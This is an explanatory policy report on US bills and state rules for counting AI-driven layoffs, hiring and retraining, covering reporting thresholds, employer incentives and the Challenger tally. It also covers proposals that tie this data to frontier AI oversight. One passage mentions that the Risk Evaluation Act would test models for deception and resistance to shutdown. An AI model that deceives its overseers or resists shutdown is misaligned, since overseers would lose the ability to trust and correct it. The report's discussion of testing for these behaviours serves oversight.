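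A California law has the same problem. SB 951, enacted on September 30, 2026, applies to mass layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology, but gives no guidance on what that phrase means. National Law Review's *New California Laws Regulate Employers' Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) warned that employers might have to assess each layoff separately. But California will at least collect more useful details. From January 1, 2027, an employer's layoff notice must list the occupations and work locations affected, the tasks it will automate and the type of technology, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026).

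New York's AI Labor Information Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026, would set a lower bar by requiring annual estimates of the employees displaced or hired "in whole or in part" because of AI. This wording would include layoffs in which AI played only a small role, so the totals would be higher, but employers would have less to argue about. The bill would apply to listed companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it in late August, when leaders from the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters urged her to, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

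The New York bill would also fine employers up to $500 a day for failing to report. The Job Impacts Act contains no penalty for a late, missing or inaccurate report, although Marsha Blackburn added penalties in a later version. Another federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency, but a company that interpreted "substantially" narrowly would not be lying. Most large companies would probably file something, because their lawyers would tell them to. The lack of a penalty would affect the quality of their answers more than whether they file, since they would have no legal reason to spend much time on them.

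### Jobs the counts would miss

Even an honest employer would leave out some of AI's effects, and the most important omission may be the jobs that employers never create. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

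The third count would include little of this, because it covers only positions that someone held during the previous quarter. If the bank normally creates 200 analyst jobs for new graduates each summer but creates 50 this year, it would not count the other 150 as unfilled positions, because nobody ever held them.

The 1.5 million figure is based on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic, so it is not a count of jobs lost to AI. The researchers called AI only a possible cause, and high interest rates or earlier overhiring could explain part of the gap. An employer asked to report jobs it never created would similarly have to guess how many people it would have hired without AI.

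Still, other evidence also suggests that hiring is worth watching. In a New York Fed survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey, very few reported laying anyone off because of AI. More reported retraining workers, and some had cut back on hiring. If that pattern is typical, the layoff count would show less of AI's effect on jobs than the other counts, even though it would get the most attention.

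Job losses among contract workers would often not be counted either. If a bank replaces a contractor's call center with a chatbot, the layoffs happen at the contractor rather than the bank. The contractor may know only that it lost a client, and if it is a private company, it may not have to report at all. The bill also covers only jobs in the United States, so it would miss cuts at a call center in Manila.

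Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI that does not do the work of the people who left. *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some technology companies say they are moving money from labor to AI investment. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the roles. The bill's first count applies only when AI has replaced or automated the workers' functions, so a company that dismissed 1,000 people to pay for a data center could report zero such layoffs.

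The bill's general duty is broader than its four counts, though. It requires employers to disclose "any artificial intelligence-related job impact", which a cautious lawyer might read as including those 1,000 layoffs. The Secretary could remove the doubt by adding a fifth count for them. Lost contracts and jobs that never existed would be harder to add, because employers often don't have the information.

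### New York's checkbox

New York has already tried asking employers whether automation caused their layoffs. The state's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies to give notice of large layoffs. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that the notice form would include a question about AI, and the state's labor department added it in March.

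The form has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers in nearly a year, covering almost 28,300 workers. None of the notices gave AI as a reason.

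The total was still zero in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). On December 3, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated that nobody had cited AI in the year after the change, but gave no newer count of notices.

One reason is that the notices cover only certain layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) lists the main thresholds for a mass layoff. An employer must give notice if, within 30 days, it lays off at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the workforce at the site. The bank's 120 layoffs, at an office of 2,000 people, would meet neither threshold. The form also wouldn't cover job losses at a company that shrank gradually by not replacing people who left.

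Employers may not have understood the question either. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory, but the state never amended the underlying law, and National Law Review pointed out that employers might wonder whether they had to answer. They might also wonder whether AI had to be the only cause of a layoff or could be one of several. A company could take "technological innovation or automation" to mean warehouse robots but not a customer service chatbot.

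Another, simpler explanation is that a company gains nothing from ticking the box and may face angry employees, bad publicity and questions from politicians if it does. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' possible reluctance as an obstacle before the state changed the form.

Employers probably cited automation in none of the 750 notices both because they were reluctant to and because few AI layoffs were large enough to need a notice. The New York Fed's survey supports the second reason, since businesses in the same region reported very few AI layoffs even when they weren't filing a notice about particular workers. But they did report some, and it would be surprising if automation had contributed to none of the layoffs in the notices.

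### The Challenger tally

National figures are very different. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI from January through November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, Giella reported. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

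The firm bases its count on companies' announcements and on mass-layoff data collected by state labor departments, according to CME Group (2026), which advises readers to use the count with caution. The count covers planned cuts and does not separate those a company will make soon from those scheduled for later. The reason listed for a cut is the one the employer gives, and nobody checks whether software took over the work.

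The monthly figures give good reason for doubt. AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7 percent in January to nearly 40 percent in May, when employers attributed 38,579 cuts to it, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026). By the end of May, the year's total of cuts attributed to AI was 87,714. Over the next five months, employers attributed only about 33,700 more cuts to AI, fewer than in May alone. By October, market and economic conditions had replaced AI as the main reason employers gave for the year's cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026).

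In November employers again blamed AI for job cuts, attributing 20,992 of 75,321 to it, according to Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026). Andy Challenger said consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies.

A few large companies can move the monthly total substantially, and changes in how executives explain layoffs may affect it too. AI's ability to replace workers is unlikely to have collapsed in the summer and recovered in November. The researcher Fabian Stephany, quoted in Outlook Business, described companies' reasoning as "We can use AI to make good excuses." The economist Daniel Zhao also cautioned that a company's stated reason for a layoff may not be the real one.

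Technology companies announced the most job cuts of any industry in 2026. Software engineers, their best-known workers, are a useful test of whether AI caused those cuts, because AI's capabilities are most advanced in software engineering and the profession has adopted it exceptionally fast. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, that AI had not replaced these workers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, at least some companies that blamed AI for layoffs were really cutting costs or paying for new equipment.

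### Would employers admit the cause?

New York's zero and Challenger's 21 percent cover different periods, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. New York counted notices from March 2025 to early 2026. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers nationally attributed 54,694 of about 1.17 million announced cuts to AI, less than 5 percent. At that rate, AI would have accounted for about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers in the New York notices. Since a handful of companies made most of the large announcements, one state could have had fewer than its share by chance.

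But the incentives also differ. An executive who blames AI for layoffs can make a shrinking company sound modern, and investors sometimes reward even a vague connection to AI. CBS News noted that shares in the sneaker maker Allbirds rose about 600 percent after the company announced a move from footwear into AI. Giving the same explanation in a layoff notice mostly creates trouble for the employer. So New York's count is probably too low, and Challenger's may well be too high.

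Reports under the Job Impacts Act would resemble the New York notices more than the announcements. Lawyers would check them, the main test would be vague, and companies would gain nothing by reporting a high number. Without further guidance, the resulting layoff count would probably be well below Challenger's.

One advantage of the bill over the checkbox is that, if the Bureau published figures for each listed company, reporters and investors could compare them with the company's other statements. Oracle, for instance, told the SEC in June 2026 that its global workforce had fallen by about 21,000 in a year, and National Law Review presented the filing as a sign that companies were starting to connect AI with job cuts more directly. The bill would require Oracle to report how many of its American layoffs were substantially due to AI. Reporters and investors could then question any company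 that credited AI for its savings in one document but reported zero AI layoffs in another.

### The case for imperfect data, and employers' objections

The sponsors argue that without the bill, Congress has no figures to work from. Representative Sara Jacobs introduced a House version in June 2026 with Nevada Democrat Steven Horsford and Guam's Republican delegate, James Moylan. She said that nobody yet knew "when, how or to what extent" AI would change the workforce, and she wanted the data so that Congress could "legislate accordingly", Giella reported. An April draft from the Office of Rep. Horsford (2026) used the same phrase, "substantially due", so the House sponsors had apparently not tried to solve the definition problem.

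Even biased reports could be useful if the bias stayed constant. If employers admitted to only half of their AI layoffs every quarter, a doubling of the real number would still appear as a doubling. Officials could also compare industries, and they would get regular figures on retraining and AI-related hiring, which neither New York's checkbox nor the Challenger tally provides. However, Challenger's experience in 2026 suggests that employers' willingness to blame AI changes from month to month, so the bias may not stay constant.

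Employers' lawyers and advisers had objected to New York's rule, and most of their objections also apply to the federal bill. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, complained that the state was adding an item to an already complex notice without explaining how to present the information or what officials would do with it. Maurer (2025), in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, wrote for the Society for Human Resource Management, an association of personnel managers, that AI-related layoffs would be hard to identify.

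The objection about cost is reasonable but not decisive. The bank would have to find out every quarter why it had dismissed each group of employees and why each vacancy remained open, and its managers may never have recorded whether AI was a reason. But large companies already track hires and departures, and the option of using an existing survey would reduce the work. Small listed companies have a stronger objection, because the bill provides for proportionate requirements only for private companies.

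The objection about definitions is more convincing, because unclear questions waste employers' time and make the answers less useful to Congress. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the consulting firm Guardian HR, told Giella that without specific guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The Labor Department could write such guidance for the federal reports, but the bill does not require it to define "substantially due".

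## How did later bills change the plan for counting AI job losses?

On March 5, 2026, four months after introducing the Job Impacts Act, Warner and Hawley tried to get some of the same figures without a new law. They and seven other senators asked the Labor Department and the federal statistical agencies to add questions about AI to existing surveys. Most of the other Senate proposals from this period also relied on surveys or on data that companies could choose to share.

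### The March 2026 letter

Five of the nine signers were Democrats: Warner, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, Tim Kaine of Virginia and Mark Kelly of Arizona. The four Republicans were Hawley, Jim Banks and Todd Young of Indiana, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The letter, as published by the U.S. Senate (2026), proposed changes to three surveys:

- The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, would get supplements on AI and questions about specific tasks.
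- The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which goes to employers, would ask about the occupations and wages of people who joined or left. It would also ask how many hires, job postings and layoffs were "directly related" to AI.
- The National Longitudinal Survey, which follows a sample of young Americans for years, would recruit a new group and ask its members about AI.

The JOLTS questions come closest to the Job Impacts Act, and they would fill one of its gaps by recording occupations. Employers also have less reason to hide AI layoffs in a confidential survey than in a report that might name them. But the survey's "directly related" is no clearer than the Act's "substantially due", and the survey would produce only totals, so nobody could compare one company's answer with what it had told investors.

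The agencies did not have to do any of this, because the statement the senators cited, which accompanied the 2026 spending law, only "encourages" the Bureau to study AI's effects on jobs. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate coalition calls for data about AI impact on labor market* reported that the Labor Department said it was reviewing the letter. In April, a group request from the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly (2026) sought $10 million to enlarge the Current Population Survey's sample. A larger sample would help because AI may first affect small groups, such as young programmers, and the survey reaches few of them each month.

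### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

Banks and Hickenlooper already had a bill that would require some of these changes. They had introduced S. 3339, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, in December 2025 with Hassan and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, is also a cosponsor.

The bill would give the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics a year to add or improve AI questions in five surveys, including the Current Population Survey. According to the text in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), the questions would cover the types of AI people use, how often they use it, which tasks it affects and whether it changes the speed or quality of their work. The agencies could limit the questions to newer technology such as language models, which would exclude a bank's old fraud-detection software. However, the bill does not include JOLTS among the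 five surveys or require questions about layoffs.

The Labor Department would also set up a program through which AI developers and companies that use AI could voluntarily share anonymized data on its adoption. The government could use the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. Participants may not be typical, so the department would have to develop ways to find and reduce the resulting bias.

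Within 90 days, the department would open an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses and plan for a range of outcomes. The hub would get no new money, and its mandate would expire after four years. The department was already close to launching its own hub by the end of April 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*.

The bill's most unusual provision would make the government's forecasts testable. For at least 15 occupations, forecasters would publish a range for employment two, four and eight years ahead. The range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile of their forecast, so if they judged their uncertainty correctly, the actual figure should fall inside it about 60 percent of the time. The department would later score each forecast and compare it with a simpler method, such as extending the past trend, so that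 Congress could judge whether to trust official predictions about AI and jobs.

Only one part of the bill would compel private employers to disclose anything. It would amend the federal WARN Act, the national counterpart of New York's law. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer's notice would have to:

- identify the AI and how the company used it;
- estimate the percentage of the job losses that were due to it;
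- describe any retraining the company had provided beforehand.

A good-faith estimate would be enough. The Labor Department would have 300 days to explain how to decide whether AI was a substantial factor. The Job Impacts Act doesn't require such guidance.

These notices would cover even fewer layoffs than New York's. Federal law generally defines a mass layoff as one affecting at least 500 people at a site within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the workforce there. The law treats the closing of a site separately, and the bill's new rule refers only to mass layoffs. Read literally, the rule would not require a company that closed a 400-person call center and replaced it with a chatbot to mention AI in its notice, though the sponsors probably did not intend that.

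### The July 2026 hearing

On July 29, 2026, Banks chaired a hearing on AI and the workforce in the HELP Committee's employment subcommittee, where Hickenlooper is the senior Democrat. Banks said the predicted mass displacement of workers had not begun, according to *Senator Banks Holds Hearing on The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026), a release from his office. He said that entry-level hiring had weakened somewhat but that AI was only one of several causes. The witness list in the committee's *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026) includes no union representative.

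Ken Clark, who runs the workforce board for Indianapolis, supported the bill. In his written testimony, *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told* (2026), he argued that AI would reshape far more jobs than it replaced, and that the greater danger was the loss of the junior positions in which people learn a profession. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, also backed the bill and asked for standard definitions, Roll Call reported.

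*AI and the American Workforce* (2026), by Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gives an example of why definitions matter. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI "in the production of goods or services" and began asking whether they used it "in any business function". The share that reported using it rose from 10 to 17 percent. The choice between "directly related" and "substantially due" could affect a count of layoffs just as much.

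She wanted Congress to go further than the bill and link businesses' survey answers to records of hiring and earnings. Researchers could then compare companies that use AI with companies that don't, and no employer would have to name the cause of a layoff. This is probably the best way to handle the attribution problem, but it would not remove it. Growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, so researchers would still have to separate AI's effects from other differences between companies.

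Palagashvili also reported that about 95 percent of businesses using AI saw no change in total employment. That is reassuring, but it is a share of businesses, not workers, so a few very large employers could cut tens of thousands of jobs without changing it much.

Her own research suggests that layoff counts miss another kind of change. Between early 2024 and early 2026, business applications with no sign of plans to hire rose 26.8 percent in the sectors most exposed to AI and fell 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. Some applicants may have left a job because AI made it easier to work alone, while others may have failed to find one. The two groups cannot be separated in the data, and she cautioned that the data do not show AI caused the increase.

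### The Workforce Transparency Act

Warner moved further from compulsory reporting on April 30, 2026, when he and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced S. 4476, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*. The bill would let AI companies and their business customers send the Labor Department statistics on how people use AI. A submission might show what share of a chatbot's conversations involved coding, writing or translation, broken down by state, age group and date. The department would combine the submissions in a public database and report to Congress every year.

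The bill doesn't call for any figures on layoffs, hiring or unfilled positions. According to a summary from Warner's office, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), AI is "currently primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs". When Warner introduced the Job Impacts Act six months earlier, he promised to show which jobs were disappearing.

Participants would have to combine and anonymize their data, and could not submit personal information, trade secrets or anything a customer contract forbids them to share. The government could not publish data in a way that identified a participant, and federal agencies could not treat a company less favorably for refusing to take part. The only enforcement power would be a court order against a participant that knowingly and willfully misrepresented its data.

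The protection for contracts could leave a large gap in the database. Layoffs happen at businesses, and many businesses buy AI under contracts that restrict what the provider may do with their data. If providers left those customers out, the figures would mostly describe consumers and smaller firms. The bill also excludes AI systems that a company designs mainly for its own use, so a bank that built its own system to automate mortgage paperwork might not appear in the data.

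Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all supported the bill, according to the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*. Their support is easy to understand, since participation would be voluntary and they would not have to disclose anything about their own layoffs. Microsoft's statement mentioned productivity gains and new jobs but not lost ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also supported the bill but said that Congress "cannot stop there". He said that AI-driven layoffs had already put more than 100,000 Americans out of work. The list of supporters included no unions.

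Researchers can still learn from usage data by combining it with employment figures. On the day of the March letter, Anthropic published a study that used a measure of how much people were automating tasks in different jobs. The study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but some evidence that employers in exposed occupations had slowed their hiring of young people, FedScoop reported. The bill would also create a working group to improve public data on employment by age and occupation together, which would not depend on companies volunteering.

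### A commission and a House bill

Warner had introduced another bill with Rounds on March 11, six days after the letter. S. 4046, the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, would create a temporary commission. Party leaders in the House and Senate would choose its ten voting members, four from Congress and six outside experts. Within seven months of enactment, the commission would have to estimate how AI would change employment in each narrowly defined industry after five and ten years, and state its confidence in the estimates. Its final report, due six months later, would recommend changes to retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes.

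The first deadline is very ambitious because the commission might not meet until day 60, which would leave about five months to produce forecasts for roughly 1,000 industries. Unlike the other bills, this one would let the commission's two co-chairs, one from each party, jointly subpoena documents and witnesses, so they could demand a company's internal records on why it had cut jobs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Sara Jacobs introduced the House version in April, according to *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

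On June 18, Steven Horsford, Jacobs and James Moylan revived compulsory reporting in the House by introducing H.R. 9352, their version of the Job Impacts Act. It has the same four counts and, like the Senate bill, no penalty. It also explicitly covers jobs in US territories, including Guam, which Moylan represents.

In a 2026 release from his office, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, Horsford argued that too many companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out". If he is right, his bill would have trouble exposing those companies, because it relies on employers' own explanations for their layoffs.

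A few days later, two House Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas, proposed having the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, look for job losses instead of having employers do it. The agency would study AI's effects on the workforce since 2022, according to *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026), from Foushee's office.

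### The bills compared

| Bill | Who would report | Compulsory? | What it would measure | Penalty | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Impacts Act, S. 3108 | Listed companies, federal agencies and some large private companies | Yes, every quarter | Layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI | None | Hawley (R), Warner (D) |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act, S. 3339 | Survey respondents, volunteer companies and employers planning mass layoffs | Only the AI statement in layoff notices | AI use, affected tasks, moves between occupations and AI's share of some mass layoffs | No new penalty; a good-faith statement is enough | Banks, Husted, Marshall (R); Hickenlooper, Hassan (D) |
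| Economy of the Future Commission Act, S. 4046 | A temporary commission | No regular reports from employers, but the commission could issue subpoenas | Forecasts of employment and federal revenue | Existing penalties for defying a congressional subpoena | Warner (D), Rounds (R) |
| Workforce Transparency Act, S. 4476 | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | No | AI use by task, place, age group and date | Court order against willful misrepresentation | Warner (D), Budd (R) |
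| House Job Impacts Act, H.R. 9352 | Same groups as S. 3108 | Yes, every quarter | Same four counts as S. 3108 | None | Horsford, Jacobs (D); Moylan (R) |

### GovAI's doubts

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization based in Britain, assessed six bills introduced in Congress by mid-March, including the Job Impacts Act, the PREPARE Act and the commission bill. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* identified two main aims, better data and more training, and questioned whether the bills would achieve either.

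GovAI asked whether anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI, a problem for the PREPARE Act's layoff notices as well as the Job Impacts Act's counts. It also asked whether anyone could reliably identify the workers AI was likely to displace, which affects forecasts. It doubted that pilot programs, grants and tax credits for training could expand quickly enough if AI's effects came faster or were worse than those of earlier technologies. It recommended stronger unemployment insurance, policies that could grow with the damage, and plans for a drastic change in the labor market.

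In October, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). One advantage of such a trigger is that help can arrive without anyone having to decide whether AI caused the unemployment.

### Did the voluntary approach give up too much?

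Of the later bills, the Workforce Transparency Act arguably weakened the plan most. The Job Impacts Act would require companies to report how many people they had laid off because of AI, and might make those figures public. The Workforce Transparency Act would not require companies to report these layoffs. It won the support of the largest AI companies, but it began with two Senate sponsors, the same number as the Job Impacts Act. Because the bill would not require those companies to do anything, their support is little evidence of whether they would accept a duty to report.

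Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that the original bill's counts would probably have been poor, because its main test was vague, it had no penalty, and employers had reasons to report low numbers. Surveys could cover slower hiring and changes in people's work, which layoff counts largely miss, and respondents would have less to fear from answering honestly. Voluntary data collection could also begin without a fight over which companies must report.

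That reply is convincing for the PREPARE Act, which had five sponsors, kept a narrow disclosure requirement, and would probably give Congress a better picture of the whole labor market than the Job Impacts Act. It is less convincing for the Workforce Transparency Act, whose data would cover where people use AI but not what happened to their jobs.

Congress could adopt both approaches. Warner sponsored both kinds of bill, and Jacobs supported both the commission and mandatory reports. The Labor Department could use surveys to estimate AI's overall effects and still require listed companies to report their own layoffs, using the PREPARE Act's guidance to decide whether AI was responsible.

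## Were worker protection and frontier AI oversight ever joined in one bill?

Two discussion drafts from 2026 combined federal oversight of frontier AI with new data on AI layoffs. One came from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the other from six members of the House. Hawley had sponsored both a testing bill and a layoff bill but kept them separate.

Lawmakers can join the two concerns in three ways:

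- They can put a labor clause in a safety bill, as Hawley and Blumenthal did when they listed damage to labor markets among the risks the Energy Department would study.
- One sponsor can introduce separate bills, each with its own partner and committee, as Hawley did.
- They can write a single bill that contains both programs.

A labor clause is easy to agree on because it requires so little. Separate bills can require more, but a senator can support one and ignore the other. Only a combined bill makes senators who want layoff reports vote for AI testing too.

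### Hawley's argument that AI threatens working people

Hawley asked for both programs, one right after the other, in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference on September 4, 2025. He said that companies should have to report "each time they replace a working man with a machine", and that the government should inspect all frontier AI systems. He introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on September 29 and the Job Impacts Act in November.

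Hawley's speech started from the claim that the American republic depends on the worth and liberty of the "common man". He accused technology leaders of denying that worth through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the body and mind. He said this belief had no place for farmers, assembly-line workers or builders, who live by physical labor. *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025), from his office, features his argument that AI also threatens ordinary people's liberty by giving more power to those who already have the most.

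He treated job loss as a loss of freedom, saying that a man who cannot find work cannot support a family, provide for his future or be independent. He cited one chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He also predicted, without giving a source, that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly". Although he spent much of the speech arguing that technology executives deserved little trust, he relied on their statements for his claims about wider job losses.

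Hawley wanted officials to inspect frontier systems so that they would understand what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He feared that a rich elite would use AI to rule everyone else, and his case had little to do with AI escaping its operators' control. This fear gave him a coherent reason to want both programs, since layoff reports and inspections would both make powerful companies disclose what they were doing. Safety researchers usually start from the danger of losing control of AI, and the Risk Evaluation Act is closer to their view than to his speech, because it would require testing models for deception and resistance to shutdown.

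Some of his demands went well beyond either bill. In the 2025 speech he said the country should reserve most jobs for humans, and that only humans should drive cars and trucks or advise on critical medical treatments. Axios reported that in June 2026 he told the Teamsters that Congress should bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers and that workers needed "rights over AI in the workplace". Neither bill would give workers such rights.

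Hawley also used the issue of AI to argue about the future of his party. He told American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of the worker, the family and the small town, according to *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office.

The same month, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026) discussed jobs, data centers and safety together. Hawley rejected a universal basic income because he thinks work gives people dignity as well as money. He wanted the government to find out what was happening in the job market and to help people adapt. By safety he meant protecting children from chatbots. The op-ed doesn't mention testing frontier models, although the introduction his office added lists the Risk Evaluation Act among his bills. Child safety was probably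 easier to argue to general readers. He could tell them about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, whereas frontier testing mostly concerns harms that have not happened yet.

### Where Blumenthal and Warner put the weight

Blumenthal emphasized testing. He wanted a federal body to examine AI models for threats to "infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties", according to the announcement from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, and he described the program as research that would inform the public. Labor was one item on that list. His main complaint was that companies skipped basic testing, which applies whether or not a product eliminates jobs.

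Senator Warner emphasized work in his AI measures. In April 2026, Warner's office (2026) listed several recent ones, including the Job Impacts Act, the commission bill and the letter to the statistical agencies. The list also included the Investing in American Workers Act, a December 2025 bill that would use the tax code to encourage employers to pay for training.

Warner was also more hopeful about AI than Hawley. "Artificial intelligence is already replacing American workers," Hawley said in *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from his office. Warner said that with better information, Congress could "make sure AI drives opportunity instead of leaving workers behind", according to his office. They could still agree to count the jobs because each could expect the results to support his view.

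Keeping the bills separate made these partnerships easier because neither Democrat had to defend the other's proposal, whether Blumenthal's ban on releasing untested models or Warner's new paperwork for every listed company.

### When does combining issues help?

Political scientists call this kind of combination issue linkage, which means tying separate questions together so that people must accept or reject them as a package. In *Negotiation Arithmetic*, a standard 1983 article on linkage in international negotiations, James Sebenius argued that adding an issue can make an agreement possible but can also destroy one.

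The same reasoning applies to votes in the Senate. Suppose that each senator gives each program a score, positive for support and negative for opposition, with larger numbers for stronger feelings. A senator votes for the package if:

score for layoff reports + score for AI testing > 0

Here is an invented Senate in which neither program could pass alone:

| Senators | Layoff reports | AI testing | Package |
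|---|---|---|---|
| 35 who mainly want layoff reports | +3 | −1 | +2, yes |
| 30 who mainly want AI testing | −1 | +3 | +2, yes |
| 35 who oppose both | −2 | −2 | −4, no |

Layoff reports alone would get 35 votes and AI testing alone would get 30. Together they would get 65, more than the 60 needed to end debate. But suppose ten of the senators who want testing object so strongly to new burdens on employers that they score layoff reports at −4. Their total for the package would fall to −1, so they would vote no and the package would get only 55 votes.

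So linking issues in one bill works best when each group cares a lot about its own issue and only mildly dislikes the other. Each added subject makes linking riskier, because a single strong objection can outweigh several mild benefits. Companies and advocacy groups behave similarly. A company that would have tolerated AI testing may spend heavily to defeat a bill that also changes copyright law.

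The Senate's committee system makes it harder to combine the two subjects in one bill. The Senate sent the Risk Evaluation Act to the Commerce Committee and the Job Impacts Act to the HELP Committee. A combined bill would normally go to the committee that handles its main subject, although party leaders can arrange for several committees to share it. If the bill went only to Commerce, HELP Committee members would have no formal say over the layoff reports until it reached the full Senate. If the committees shared it, either chair could probably delay the whole package. Because Hawley kept the bills separate, a chair who blocked one could not block the other, but he needed both chairs to act to pass both bills.

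### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Senator Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, tried a much larger combination. She outlined the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on December 19, 2025, and said she looked forward to introducing it in the new year, according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump had recently signed an executive order against state AI laws and called for a single national standard. Blackburn later told a Commerce Committee hearing that Trump had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*.

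The December version of *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Blackburn's office, included Hawley's two programs and more oversight of frontier AI than he had proposed. Large developers would have had to write plans for managing catastrophic risks and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies trying to build artificial general intelligence would have had to send annual progress reports to a new Federal AI Safety Institute.

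On March 18, 2026, Blackburn released the full text as a discussion draft of 291 pages. The March edition of Senator Blackburn's office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* keeps Hawley's programs but omits some of the other frontier rules:

| Subject | December 2025 outline | March 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI layoffs | Quarterly reports to the Labor Department | Same |
| Energy Department testing | Developers must take part before releasing a model | Same |
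| Catastrophic-risk plans | Required of large developers | Not mentioned |
| Harm from AI products | Federal and state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers | Same |
| State laws on catastrophic risk | Overridden by federal law | Not mentioned |
| Section 230, which shields websites from liability for users' posts | Weaker protection | Protection would end |

The layoff title had penalties that the Job Impacts Act lacked. Employers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation, CFO Dive reported, and the government and private individuals could sue to enforce the reporting rules. Courts could order a company to correct its figures, and winning plaintiffs could recover their lawyers' fees. If each missing report counted as one violation, a bank that never reported would risk up to $4 million a year.

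CFO Dive's account also includes the reports to Homeland Security, which are missing from the March summary, so it may partly describe the earlier version. If it is right about the fines, employers would have a much stronger reason to answer carefully. A clear definition of an AI layoff would also matter more, since a company could end up in court over its interpretation.

The Energy Department title closely follows the Risk Evaluation Act, and the liability title comes from Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act. The liability title would let people sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. A business that used someone else's AI could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The harms covered include death, physical injury, psychological anguish and financial loss, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump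 Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). But a worker replaced by software that worked as intended would probably have no claim, because her job loss would not make the software defective.

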